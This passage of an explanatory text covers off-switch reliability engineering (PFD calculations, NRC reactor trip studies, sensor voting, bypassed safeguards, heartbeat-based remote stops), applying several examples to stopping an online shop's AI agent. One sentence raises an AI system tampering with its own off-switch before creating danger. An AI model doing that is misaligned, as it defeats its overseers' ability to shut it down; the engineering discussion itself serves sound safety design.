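By the mid-1990s, the breakers were no longer the weakest part of the system. The NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, which covers 1984 to 1995, estimates that the automatic trip would fail about once in 45,000 demands. Common-cause failures account for about 95 per cent of that risk. The breakers contribute 7 per cent, while the two identical circuit boards that send them the trip signal, one for each breaker, contribute 46 per cent. In 1989, maintenance disabled both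 boards at one plant, but staff found the fault before the reactor returned to power.

The extra coil can't help with this, because its automatic signal comes through the same board. The NRC's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes an arrangement in which the board's signal acts on both the undervoltage device and the shunt coil. Using two different devices protects a stop path only against faults beyond the point where their routes separate. The manual switch bypasses the boards, which is the main reason the estimated failure rate falls by about three quarters when the estimate includes operator action. For Westinghouse reactors, the NRC's *Issue 115* also describes a required backup independent of the whole trip system. It shuts off the turbine and starts an auxiliary supply of water to the steam generators, so the reactor keeps some cooling even if the rods don't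 drop.

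## Calculating how often the stop will fail

Most stop paths go years without being needed, so counting failures at one site reveals little about their reliability. Engineers instead estimate how often each part breaks and combine the estimates into a *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the average chance that the stop path will not work when needed. A PFD of 0.01 means that the stop path fails about once in every hundred times it is needed.

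### The PFD of a single part

Only faults that can prevent a stop count towards the PFD. A burnt-out relay coil doesn't count because it stops the conveyor at once, but a welded contact can prevent a stop and stay hidden until somebody presses the button. Engineers write λ (lambda) for the rate at which a part develops these hidden dangerous faults, usually per hour. A *proof test* is a periodic test meant to reveal them, and T is the time between tests.

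Suppose that each test finds any hidden fault and that staff repair it at once. Just after a test, the chance that the part has a hidden fault is zero. If faults arise at a constant rate, the chance t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly λt when λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in nearly a straight line, reaches λT just before the next test, and drops back to zero. A demand can come at any moment, so the PFD is the average height of that line, which is half its peak:

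PFD ≈ λT/2

The shortcut is accurate to within half a per cent when λT is below 0.01, the limit given in the course notes *Calculation of system reliability metrics*.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, consider a part that develops two hidden dangerous faults per million hours. (An RBD, or "reliability block diagram", shows which parts a system needs to work.) If staff test the part once a year, the formula gives a PFD of about 0.009. On average, about 56 years would pass before a test found a fault, and a site with 25 such parts would find one roughly every second year. A single site therefore has little chance of checking whether its value for λ is right. Designers usually take the value from a manufacturer's certificate or a database that pools records from many sites.

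The PFD is also the fraction of time that the part is out of order, which for this part is about 77 hours a year. If the system keeps running while staff repair a known fault, the repair time also counts. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a subsea well's safety valve, which staff test every six months. Hidden faults contribute about 0.018 to its PFD, and waiting a month for a rig to do repairs adds 0.006.

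### Series, parallel and common causes

Parts are in *series* when the stop needs all of them, like the conveyor's button, relay and contactor. A fault in any one defeats the stop, so the stop's PFD is approximately the sum of the parts' PFDs. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts the times when two parts are broken at once, but the difference is negligible when each PFD is small.

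Parts are in *parallel* when any one of them is enough to stop the system. The term describes which parts the stop needs, not how they are wired. Two contactors one after the other in the same cable are in parallel in this sense, because either can cut the power.

A parallel pair fails only when both parts have failed. If two identical parts fail independently, the chance that both have failed after t hours is about (λt)², and averaging over the test interval T gives a PFD of (λT)²/3. Multiplying the two separate PFDs would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because staff test both parts on the same day, so both are most likely to be faulty just before the next test. Testing one part halfway between the tests of the other would cut the pair's PFD by 38 per cent.

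Multiplying works only for faults that arise separately. To allow for common causes, engineers assume that a share β (beta) of each part's hidden faults disables all the parallel parts at once. That share behaves like one extra part in series with the pair:

PFD of a pair ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The first term is the square of a small number, so the second usually dominates even when β is only a few per cent.

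Choosing β takes considerable judgement. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training workshop from an industry group, uses 10 per cent for sensors and valves and 2 per cent for most of the electronics between them. It says designers often take the most cautious value without evaluating their own system. Even that value can be too low, since the NRC's model of the Salem breakers implied a β of about 19 per cent.

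### The button, relay and contactor

In this example, a conveyor runs all year and its staff test the stop once a year, so T is 8,760 hours. The failure rates are illustrative.

| Part | λ per hour | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0009 |
| Relay | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0004 |
| Contactor | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0022 |
| Whole stop path | | 0.0035 |

The stop would fail about once in 285 demands, and the contactor accounts for more than 60 per cent of those failures, so a second contactor seems worth adding. With β at 10 per cent, the pair would have a PFD of about 0.00022, a tenth of that for one contactor. Nearly all of this comes from common causes; if the two failed independently, the PFD would be about 0.000006. Adding the second contactor lowers the PFD of the whole path to about 0.0015, or one failure in 650 demands.

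A third identical contactor would barely reduce the total in this model, which assumes that common causes disable all three. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since something that disables two contactors may not disable the third. The PDS method, from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, therefore halves β when any one of three parts is enough. Even then the total would fall only to about 0.0014, because the button now accounts for more than half of it. Testing the whole path every six months instead would cut the total to less than 0.0008, but would add work and cause some wear.

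Final elements often account for most of the PFD in industrial systems too. The 61508 Association analyses a system that protects a pipeline from high pressure, with three sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves. The valves account for about 81 per cent of the total PFD of 0.0013. The electronics account for less than 0.2 per cent, so spending money on better electronics would barely reduce the total.

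The conveyor's figures don't include the chance that a person fails to press the button. The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary*, on one family of nuclear reactors, assumes that operators fail to shut down the reactor by hand once in 100 times. The same value would raise the conveyor's PFD from 0.0035 to 0.0135, and the second contactor would then lower the total by only about 15 per cent. Warehouse workers may well do worse than trained reactor operators, as the passers-by at Davis station did, so clear signs and training could be a better investment than the second contactor.

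### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 groups PFDs into four *safety integrity levels*, each covering a factor of ten. The risk reduction is 1 divided by the PFD.

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

If we count only the hardware, the conveyor's stop falls in the level 2 band with either one contactor or two. With two contactors and a test every six months, it would reach the level 3 band. These bands are for stops that people need less than about once a year. For stops needed more often, engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

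The level a system needs depends on how often the danger arises and how much harm it does. Suppose each belt needs an emergency stop once in ten years. With a PFD of 0.0035, each belt's stop would fail when needed about once in 2,900 years. That may be safe enough for one warehouse, but a company with 1,000 such belts should expect a failure about every three years.

### Adding a dependency or adding a trigger

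An added dependency is one more part in series, so it always raises the PFD of every stop that uses it. An added trigger is in parallel with the button, so it leaves the button's PFD unchanged unless the two share parts that a fault in the new trigger can disable.

The thermostat on the conveyor's motor can be connected either way. Suppose the thermostat has a PFD of 0.004 and a small computer has a PFD of 0.005, mostly because its program may hang without anyone noticing.

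| Design | PFD when somebody presses the button | PFD when the motor overheats and nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Button only | 0.0035 | 1 |
| Thermostat wired into the button's circuit | 0.0035 | 0.0066 |
| Computer reads both and controls the contactor | 0.0085 | 0.0116 |

The computer more than doubles the PFD of the button. A thermostat wired into the circuit detects the same overheating without making the button less reliable. The computer might still be worth having if there were no other way to detect overheating, since a stop that works 99 times in 100 is far better than none. If the warehouse wants the computer for other reasons, it can add the computer as another trigger, with its own contact in the circuit, and wire the button directly to the relay so that the button doesn't depend on the computer.

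Something counts as a dependency if its failure would disable the stop. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the calculation must include a power supply of this kind as another part in series. The conveyor's supply adds nothing to the PFD, because the belt stops without it. An energize-to-trip circuit needs power to trigger the stop, so the calculation has to include its battery.

Shared parts also limit how much a new trigger can help. If workers would notice an overheating motor themselves, the thermostat and the button back each other up, but both need the relay and the contactor. The PFD for overheating therefore can't fall below about 0.0026, however many triggers the warehouse adds. A shared part can also let a faulty trigger disable the button, for example if a crushed thermostat cable feeds stray current to the relay.

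A new trigger also brings spurious stops, for which series and parallel change places, as Ye (2020) shows in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*.

### Reliability studies of US reactors

The NRC commissioned calculations of this kind for the shutdown systems of four manufacturers' reactors. Researchers reviewed thousands of plant reports and estimated how often each kind of component failed, alone and together with its duplicates. They combined the estimates in a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would prevent a shutdown. In *Reliability Study*, which covers Westinghouse reactors, Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) worked from components because no complete shutdown system had failed during the years they examined.

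The table gives the estimated failures per million demands, with and without an operator who can also trip the reactor by hand. The figures for two of the manufacturers come from the NRC's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*.

| Design | Period | Events reviewed | Automatic trip only | Share from common causes | With manual trip | Improvement |
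|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse (two versions) | 1984–1995 | 15,000 | 22 and 20 | about 95% | 5.5 and 4.5 | about 75% |
| General Electric | 1984–1995 | 7,000 | 5.8 | almost 100% | 2.6 | 55% |
| Combustion Engineering, group 1 | 1984–1998 | 2,400 for all groups | 6.5 | about 99% | 5.7 | 13% |
| Combustion Engineering, groups 2 and 3 | 1984–1998 | as above | 7.5 | about 99% | 1.9 | 75% |
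| Combustion Engineering, group 4 | 1984–1998 | as above | 7.2 | about 99% | 1.6 | 78% |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Oconee | 1984–1998 | 600 for both designs | 0.78 | over 99% | 0.0087 | 99% |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Davis-Besse | 1984–1998 | as above | 1.6 | over 99% | 0.84 | 48% |

The estimates are uncertain, so small differences between designs mean little. For the first Westinghouse version, for example, the 90 per cent range runs from 5.8 to 57 failures per million.

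Common causes account for most failures in every design because the systems have so many duplicate parts that independent faults rarely disable enough of them to cause a failure. Engineers once expected more from this redundancy. Eide and colleagues recount that in 1969, when the industry estimated the frequency of a failed shutdown at less than one in a million per year, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that common causes might make the systems less reliable than people thought.

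Across all the manufacturers' designs, the NRC attributes 80 per cent of common-cause events to normal wear or to parts drifting out of specification, 7 per cent to design and manufacturing, and 6 per cent to human error. Most of these events degraded the parts without completely breaking them. In a more serious case in 1984, unsuitable seat material affected all the valves that start a shutdown in a General Electric system. The NRC thinks a rule requiring tests of a tenth of the control rods every four months helped staff catch problems like this before they became catastrophic.

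Adding more parts did not always help. Some Combustion Engineering plants have eight trip breakers and others have four. According to the NRC's *Reliability Study* of these reactors, the eight-breaker arrangement is about 41 per cent more likely to fail, because more combinations of stuck breakers leave the control rods powered. The study also added a third automatic trip signal to the two in its model. This more than halved the probability of failure from the sensors and their electronics, but they accounted for only about a tenth of the total, so the whole system's probability of failure fell by only about 7 per cent.

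### Why the manual trip helped some designs more

All these estimates assume that operators fail one time in 100, but the improvement from a manual trip ranges from 13 to 99 per cent, depending mainly on where the manual signal joins the stop path.

At Oconee, almost all the risk comes from the sensors and logic, which the manual trip doesn't use. Adding the manual trip makes failure about 100 times less likely, because the operator would have to fail too. At Davis-Besse, the sensors and logic account for only 48 per cent of the risk, and the manual trip removes nearly all of that. Most of the rest comes from control rods that might stick, which the manual trip can't free. The NRC's *Reliability Study* of Babcock & Wilcox reactors explains that the two automatic trips at Oconee release different groups of rods, while at Davis-Besse both release the same rods.

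The Combustion Engineering designs are an even closer comparison. In group 1, the manual switch cuts power to the coils of the same contactors that the automatic system uses, and those contactors account for 74 per cent of the risk. In the other groups, the switch bypasses the corresponding relays and acts directly on the breakers. The manual trip at General Electric plants also shares relays and valves with the automatic one, which limits its benefit to 55 per cent.

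A designer can estimate the benefit of a backup trigger in advance by adding up the risk from the parts it bypasses. The backup can remove at most that much of the risk, and less if it is unreliable. Operators may be more reliable than the NRC assumed, or much less. The plants' own studies used operator failure rates from 0.001 to 0.5, and at 0.5 the improvement at Oconee would be about 50 per cent instead of 99.

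### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas cover parts that break at random. Mistakes in a system's specification, design, software or maintenance cause *systematic* failures, which have no comparable λ. The IEC (2022), which publishes IEC 61508, cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The specification was the primary cause in 44 per cent of them, and more than 60 per cent had causes present before the equipment entered service. This is a small sample of systems that went wrong, so it doesn't give the share for off-switches in general. But a calculation that covers only broken parts could easily miss most of the risk. The passenger alarm at Holland Park, for example, could have had an excellent PFD, because it stopped the train as its designers intended.

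Software is particularly hard to fit into the formulas because it doesn't wear out. A bug is present from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. Two copies of the same program have the same bugs, so β for bugs is close to 100 per cent. A proof test will miss a bug unless it recreates those conditions. To reach an integrity level under IEC 61508, a system therefore needs both a low enough PFD and software that developers specified, wrote and checked as the standard requires.

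The calculation also assumes that the demand and the fault are unrelated, which is wrong if a fire burns through the stop circuit's cables. The assumption is even less realistic for a deliberate attacker, or an AI system that tampers with its own off-switch, because either can disable the switch before creating the danger. The new edition of the standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), on which voting closed in November 2026, requires designers to consider attacks in their hazard and risk analysis but otherwise leaves security to other standards.

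Some failure rates are unknown. General Electric reactors have backup valves that may contribute a lot to safety, but nobody had collected failure data on them. The researchers assumed that staff tested the backup valves every 18 months and that these valves failed about as often as the main ones, and recommended checking both assumptions.

Even when people have counted failures, their estimates can differ widely if failures are rare. In 1976, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, estimated that reactor shutdown systems fail 0.7 times per million demands, based on no failures in 110,000 shutdowns, most of them on naval reactors. Two years later, an NRC report gave an estimate more than 150 times higher, 110 per million, based on one failure in about 700 years of reactor operation.

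Designers of off-switches for AI agents probably have even less data. A company could test how often its own switch fails by repeatedly revoking a test agent's keys. About 300 trials without a failure would give it 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is below 0.01, and about 3,000 would give it the same confidence that the PFD is below 0.001. This works only if the trials resemble a real emergency, in which the agent may be running many more copies and the revocation service may be overloaded.

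## Choosing sensors and other automatic triggers

A low PFD helps little if nothing triggers the stop. Where people can't be relied on to trigger it, the designer has to decide which dangers need a sensor, how many sensors to fit, and how many must agree before the system stops.

### When a button isn't enough

Some dangers develop too fast for a person to press a button in time. Suppose a worker's glove catches on a conveyor half a metre from a roller, and the belt moves at half a metre per second. The glove reaches the roller in one second, but a colleague probably needs two or three to notice and press the button. A light barrier, which detects anything that interrupts a beam of light, can open the circuit in a fraction of a second. The belt then has to coast to a stop, and if that takes two seconds, the designer has to put the beam further from the roller or fit a guard.

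Slower dangers often go unnoticed. Methyl mercaptan, the chemical that killed four workers at DuPont's La Porte plant in 2014, smells like rotten cabbage at two parts per billion. But the US Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) reports that exposure dulls the sense of smell. One operator who walked into the gas felt ill but couldn't smell it.

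Software can also act faster than people can check it. A counter that stops the online shop's agent after 20 orders in five minutes would limit the damage from unwanted orders, but it might also stop the agent on the first day of a sale.

### False readings and upkeep

Fire detectors show how many harmless things can set off a sensor. *Identifying Characteristic Fire Properties with Stationary and Non-Stationary Fire Alarm Systems* lists dust, fog, steam, sabotage, faulty circuits and poor maintenance among the causes of false alarms. In Poland in 2021, automatic systems accounted for 42.7 per cent of false fire alarms but only 1.3 per cent of real ones. The second figure may be low partly because many fires start where there is no such system.

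Sensors also need power, cleaning and testing. The National Fire Protection Association's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that battery-powered alarms operated in 81 per cent of fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 94 per cent for alarms wired to the mains. The type of battery also matters. In *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, Yang, Jones and colleagues tested the alarm nearest the kitchen in 628 rural Iowa homes, three and a half years after installation. They found that 87 per cent of the alarms with lithium batteries still worked, compared with 79 per cent of those with carbon-zinc batteries.

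How strongly people are tempted to bypass a sensor depends partly on how often it stops the system needlessly, which the designer can estimate.

### How voting changes the spurious stop rate

IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious stops. Ye notes that engineers often ignore this requirement and that the standard gives no formula for the rate.

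Let f be the number of false trips per detector per year. If any one of N detectors can stop the system, each false trip causes a spurious stop:

Spurious stops per year, any one of N ≈ Nf

This slightly overcounts, because a cloud of dust that sets off three detectors at once causes only one stop.

With two-out-of-three voting, one of the three detectors trips first about 3f times a year. The system stops only if one of the other two also trips before staff have repaired the first. If the repair takes R years, the chance of that is about 2fR, so independent false trips cause about 6f²R stops a year. The full formula also allows for β, the share of false trips that affect all the detectors at once:

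Spurious stops per year, two of three ≈ 6(1 − β)²f²R + βf

This β may differ from the one used for missed stops. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the standard checklist for estimating β may not suit false trips, because their causes can differ from those of missed stops.

### Three detectors and one danger a century

In this illustrative example, a danger arises once a century. Each detector catches 80 per cent of dangers and trips falsely once every two years, so f is 0.5. Repairs take 8 hours, β is 10 per cent, and the detectors miss dangers independently of one another.

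| Arrangement | Dangers caught | Spurious stops per year | Share of stops that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80% | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| Any of three | 99.2% | 1.5 | 0.7% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.05 | 15% |
| Two of four | 97.3% | 0.05 | 16% |

The any-of-three arrangement misses a danger only when all three detectors miss it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Two-of-three catches a danger when all three detect it (51.2 per cent) or exactly two do (38.4 per cent), for a total of 89.6 per cent. Almost all its spurious stops come from common causes, because two independent false trips would coincide only about once in 900 years.

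Most stops are false in every arrangement because the danger is rare. If a detector caught every danger but falsely tripped once every two years, only 2 per cent of its stops would be genuine. When any one of three detectors can trigger a stop, someone who worked at the site for thirty years would see about 45 false stops and most likely no genuine one.

Two-of-three voting misses fewer dangers and causes fewer spurious stops than a single detector, and adding a fourth detector catches most of the dangers that voting misses. These advantages depend on prompt repairs. If a falsely tripped detector stays tripped for a month, a false trip by either of the others stops the system, and the spurious stop rate for two-of-three triples to 0.15 a year.

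### When people bypass the detectors

The any-of-three arrangement catches the most dangers, but only while it is switched on. If staff bypass it 10 per cent of the time, it catches about 89 per cent of dangers, slightly fewer than a two-of-three arrangement that nobody bypasses. If they bypass it more than about 19 per cent of the time, it catches fewer than a single detector that nobody bypasses.

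Ten per cent of a year is about 35 days. At 1.5 false stops a year, the detectors would be off for that long if staff left them off for a little over three weeks after each stop. This seems plausible at a site that is waiting for a spare part, or where nobody is responsible for switching the detectors back on.

Home smoke alarms provide some of the best evidence on how people respond to false alarms. Ionization alarms react faster to flames but also to cooking, while photoelectric alarms, which use light to detect smoke, cause fewer false alarms. In *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*, Mueller, Sidman and colleagues (2008) assigned one type or the other to 761 households in Washington state. After nine months, 20 per cent of the ionization alarms were not working, compared with 5 per cent of the photoelectric ones. The most common reason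 was a missing or disconnected battery. In *Not all smoke alarms created equal*, Tormey (2008) reports that residents most often gave false alarms as their reason for removing or disconnecting the battery.

An earlier study in four Alaskan villages, *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* (Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, 2000), found a similar gap. Ionization alarms produced more than eight times as many false alarms as photoelectric ones. After six months, residents had disconnected 19 per cent of the ionization alarms, compared with 4 per cent of the photoelectric ones.

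In the Iowa trial, the gap between the two types was smaller, with 80 and 86 per cent still working. Yang and colleagues also found that alarms that had recently gone off falsely had about half the odds of working. This comparison is weaker than the one between alarm types, because the researchers assigned the types at random but relied on residents' reports of false alarms.

These studies make a bypass rate of 10 or even 19 per cent look realistic, although a smoke alarm is easier to disable than most industrial detectors and doesn't shut anything down. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, offers some support from industrial machines. It surveyed 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27 per cent of machines, including 10 per cent permanently.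 The respondents chose to take part, and their estimates cover safeguards that slow the work down as well as those that trip falsely.

The survey also suggests that people leave a safeguard alone if it rarely gets in their way. About 45 per cent of respondents said that workers often or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15 per cent said the same of light barriers and similar devices. Respondents also estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33 per cent of machines where superiors tolerated the practice, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere.

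The break-even figures assume that danger is no more likely during a bypass than at other times. That is probably too optimistic. Respondents most often named troubleshooting and fault clearance as the tasks for which workers defeat safeguards. During those tasks, people are often close to moving parts and the machine is already behaving abnormally.

### The alarms at La Porte

People can also ignore a detector that is still connected. On the night of the La Porte release, staff had been trying to clear a blocked pipe. Staff blamed condensate for the high-pressure alarms that began at 2:51 a.m. Between 3:01 and 3:13, a worker, probably the shift supervisor, opened valves on the third floor to drain what should have been mostly water. Methyl mercaptan came out and killed the supervisor.

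Three gas detectors set off alarms on the control panel between 3:24 and 3:26. The third floor had no gas detectors, according to The Texas Tribune (2015), which may explain why at least 11 minutes passed before the first alarm. The operator at the panel acknowledged the alarms but was concentrating on the high pressure, and he didn't remember them afterwards.

CSB found that staff had come to accept these alarms as normal, partly because they were so frequent. Real leaks had set off at least some of the earlier alarms, so more accurate detectors would not have solved the problem. Staff had smelled the chemical every day without feeling any harm, and many didn't realise it could kill.

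DuPont had set the detectors to go off at 25 parts per million, two and a half times the legal ceiling for exposure. That was also the highest level they could show, so a leak that just reached it gave the same reading as one many times larger. The building had no automatic lights or sirens to warn people outside the control room. After a call for help at 3:30, three operators ran in without breathing equipment, and one died.

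Control room staff took about 40 minutes to grasp the extent of the release. After about three hours they turned off the pump feeding the leak, and after seven they isolated the storage tank. If alarms from any two of the three detectors had stopped the pump automatically, it would have stopped at about 3:26 instead of 6:02. That would have been too late to save the supervisor, and the gas already in the building might still have killed the others.

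An automatic stop would also have given staff a strong motive to bypass the detectors if ordinary leaks had kept stopping the pump. The plant needed to fix the small leaks, and it could have used two thresholds, a low one to warn people and a higher one to stop the pump. This would have required a longer scale, which the detectors could provide.

### Shared blind spots

Misses were independent in the three-detector example, but detectors of the same type often miss the same dangers. Suppose that all three detectors always miss the same 10 per cent of dangers, perhaps because these start in a room without a detector. Each detector still catches 80 per cent overall, so these dangers make up half of its misses.

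| Share of misses common to all three | One detector | Any of three | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| Half | 80% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| All | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If all three detectors share half their misses, any-of-three misses about 10 per cent of dangers instead of 0.8 per cent. That is only three percentage points better than two-of-three, and a bypass rate of just over 3 per cent cancels the advantage. If they share all their misses, the extra detectors catch nothing new, and any-of-three triples the false stops. A different kind of detector, or one in a different place, may then help more than another copy.

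Voting can make matters worse if two detectors are wrong in the same way. Airbus A320-family aircraft have three sensors that measure the angle at which the air meets the wings. If the angle is too steep, the wings lose lift, so computers push the nose down when the readings approach that angle. The computers compare the three readings and disregard one that differs too much from the average.

On 5 November 2014, two of these sensors froze at almost the same angle while an A321 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The protection acts at a smaller angle as the aircraft speeds up, and that angle eventually fell below the frozen readings. The German air accident bureau (BFU, 2015) reports that the nose dropped and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. During the descent, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one working. The aircraft lost about 4,000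 feet before the crew levelled it off, and nobody was hurt.

Frozen sensors can also hide a real danger. In November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan while its crew was checking the same protection, killing all seven people on board. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, from the French air accident bureau (BEA), says that two of the sensors had stopped moving earlier in the flight. They could not register the steeper angle as the aircraft slowed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had not shielded the sensors properly when they rinsed the aircraft, and water got into at least two of them and later froze. The same rinse had therefore disabled enough sensors to make the vote among them fail.

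### Any trigger may request a stop, and none may veto one

When triggers are combined, each should be able to cause a stop but not block one, and the manual path should join the automatic path only at the final element. The thermostat wired into the conveyor's circuit can't block a stop, because it can open the circuit but can't hold it closed.

Suppose a warehouse has had too many false stops from a smoke detector, so it lets the detector stop the belt only if a camera also detects smoke. A dirty camera lens can now prevent a stop. If each device independently detects 80 per cent of fires, both will detect only 64 per cent.

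It makes sense to treat three detectors with two-out-of-three voting as a single trigger, because they look for the same danger and no one of them can block the other two. The voting may appear to break the rule, since two silent detectors can outvote one that has found something, but the rule applies to the group as a whole, which must not be able to block the thermostat or the button. False stops from separate groups add up, so the designer needs to set a limit for the whole system. For example, ten groups with 0.05 false stops a year each would stop the system about once every two years.

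Keeping the manual path separate matters because people may press the button when the automatic system has failed, as at Salem. On the conveyor, the sensors and the button would each have their own relay and share only the contactor. This lowers the minimum PFD for overheating slightly, from about 0.0026 to 0.0022. The PFD doesn't capture the larger benefit, which is protection against bugs and wrong settings in the sensors' logic.

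A bypass prevents a detector from triggering a stop, and staff sometimes need one to make repairs. The design should let them bypass only one detector at a time, show clearly that it is bypassed, and restore it or raise an alarm after a fixed period. With two-out-of-three voting, the bypassed detector can count as a vote to stop, so either of the other two can trigger one. In the example, the remaining pair would catch 96 per cent of dangers during the 8-hour repair, with about a 1 in 1,100 chance of a false stop in that time.

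### When a false stop is dangerous

The rule works well if a needless stop wastes only time and money. But Perez points out that an unwarranted escalator stop can injure riders. Lundteigen and Rausand note that mistakenly closing a valve on the outlet of an oil production separator can create a hazard, since oil and gas may still be flowing into the separator.

The designer can compare the harm from false stops with the harm from missed dangers. In the three-detector example, any-of-three catches about one more danger per thousand years than two-of-three, but it causes about 1,450 more false stops. Any-of-three is better only if a missed danger does at least 1,500 times as much harm as a false stop. If half the misses are shared, the required ratio rises to about 4,900. Any-of-three may pass that test if a false stop loses an hour's production and the danger is an explosion, but it probably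 won't if stops often injure people.

The first remedy is a gentler safe state. An escalator could slow down over a second or two instead of stopping abruptly, and a plant could close the separator's inlet before its outlet. If this makes false stops harmless enough, the designer can keep the rule unchanged.

An aircraft in flight has no state that is always safe to switch to, because pushing the nose down prevents a stall in one situation and may cause a crash in another. If any one sensor could trigger that action, a single frozen sensor could endanger the aircraft. The designer therefore has to require agreement between sensors, preferably ones that are unlikely to fail in the same conditions, and accept that the protection will sometimes miss a real danger.

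The pilots also need to be able to override the protection. On the A321, they had to keep pulling back on the control stick to stay level. On advice from technicians on the ground, they then switched off the unit that processed one of the frozen sensors' readings, which disabled the protection and restored normal handling. The European aviation regulator EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) warned that in the worst case even pulling the stick all the way back might not have stopped the descent. It ordered airlines to replace the two main sensors on affected aircraft with a model designed to cope better with heavy rain, but allowed one older type to remain in the standby position.

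A veto lets pilots switch off even a protection that is working correctly, so they need an independent way to judge whether the protection is wrong. The A321's crew checked the aircraft's pitch and engine power against figures in the handbook, which confirmed that their airspeed reading was correct.

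## Adding network links, software and remote commands

Only someone near the conveyor can press its stop button. Suppose the company also wants a control room in another town to be able to stop the belt. The control room's signal would travel over the internet to a gateway, a small computer in the warehouse that can open the stop circuit. The control room could either send a message to stop the belt, or keep sending a regular signal, called a heartbeat, that lets the belt run, and stop sending it in an emergency.

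### What a stop message depends on

A remote stop message has to pass through the network link and the gateway, which adds two more parts in series. In this illustrative example, the link works 99.9 per cent of the time and the gateway 99.95 per cent, so they add 0.001 and 0.0005 to the PFD. The wired stop with two contactors already had a PFD of 0.0015, so the remote stop has a PFD of 0.003, or about one failure in 330 demands. The button beside the belt is as reliable as before, as long as it is still wired directly to the relay.

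A fire or power cut can cause the emergency and also break the network link. If the link is down in one emergency out of ten, the PFD is above 0.1, even if the supplier reports a high average uptime for the year.

The gateway can also send back a confirmation once the contactors have opened. If no confirmation arrives within seconds, control room staff know that somebody needs to phone the warehouse. The confirmation doesn't make the original message more likely to arrive.

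### What a heartbeat costs

With a heartbeat, losing the link triggers the stop instead of blocking it. The PFD goes back to about 0.0015, plus whatever the heartbeat timer adds.

The drawback is false stops. A link that is down for 0.1 per cent of the year is down for about 526 minutes. If outages last five minutes on average, that makes about 105 interruptions a year, and the gateway adds about 53 more if its outages are equally short. If somebody has to spend half an hour walking over and resetting the belt each time, the link's nine hours of outages lead to about 53 hours of work.

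The heartbeat looks like a poor choice for the conveyor. If the belt needs a remote emergency stop once in ten years, the heartbeat causes about a million false stops for each missed stop it prevents. A better link reduces both numbers by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. The heartbeat makes more sense when the danger is likely to disable the link too, or when somebody might cut the link on purpose.

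### Choosing the timeout

The timer can wait past the first missing pulse before stopping the system. A longer timeout avoids stopping it during short outages but lets it run longer after a real stop command. The table shows this tradeoff for the online shop's agent, which places four orders a minute, with only the link in use. It assumes that outages end at a constant rate, so the share lasting longer than t minutes is e^(−t/5).

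| Timeout | False stops per year | Orders the agent could still place |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 102 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 86 | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 39 | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 60 |
| 30 minutes | 0.3 | 120 |

The shop's specification allows a five-minute timeout, which means about 39 false stops a year. A second link from another supplier would reduce that number, but if 10 per cent of outages hit both links, about four false stops a year would remain. Long timeouts probably prevent fewer false stops than the table indicates, because a link that usually drops out for seconds can be down for a day when a digger cuts the cable.

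Sending both signals avoids much of the delay. A stop message acts within seconds when the link is up, and the heartbeat's timeout matters only when the link is down. The shop could then choose a milder response to a missing heartbeat, such as holding new orders until the heartbeat returns. New orders should resume automatically only if nobody has issued a stop in the meantime.

Many spacecraft have a timer that any valid command resets. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft tries its backup receivers in turn instead of shutting down, which is the right response when losing contact is the danger. Voyager 2 recovered from a failed receiver this way.

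### A railway rule for silence

The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule on detonators, the explosive charges clipped to the rails behind a stalled train, combined a message with something like a heartbeat. Drivers were to treat silence as a danger signal only after running over a detonator.

An off-switch can work the same way. The shop's agent could run without a heartbeat until a monitor raises a warning. After that, it could run only while a person keeps renewing permission. If warnings are in force for 2 per cent of the year, link outages would cause about two false stops a year instead of 105.

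The warning works only if it arrives. The railway allowed for a missed warning by putting extra detonators where the following train would meet them first. Perez describes the guard laying one detonator a quarter of a mile behind the stalled train, another at half a mile, and three close together at three-quarters of a mile or more. The shop could likewise send its warning by more than one route.

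### A rocket destroyed on course

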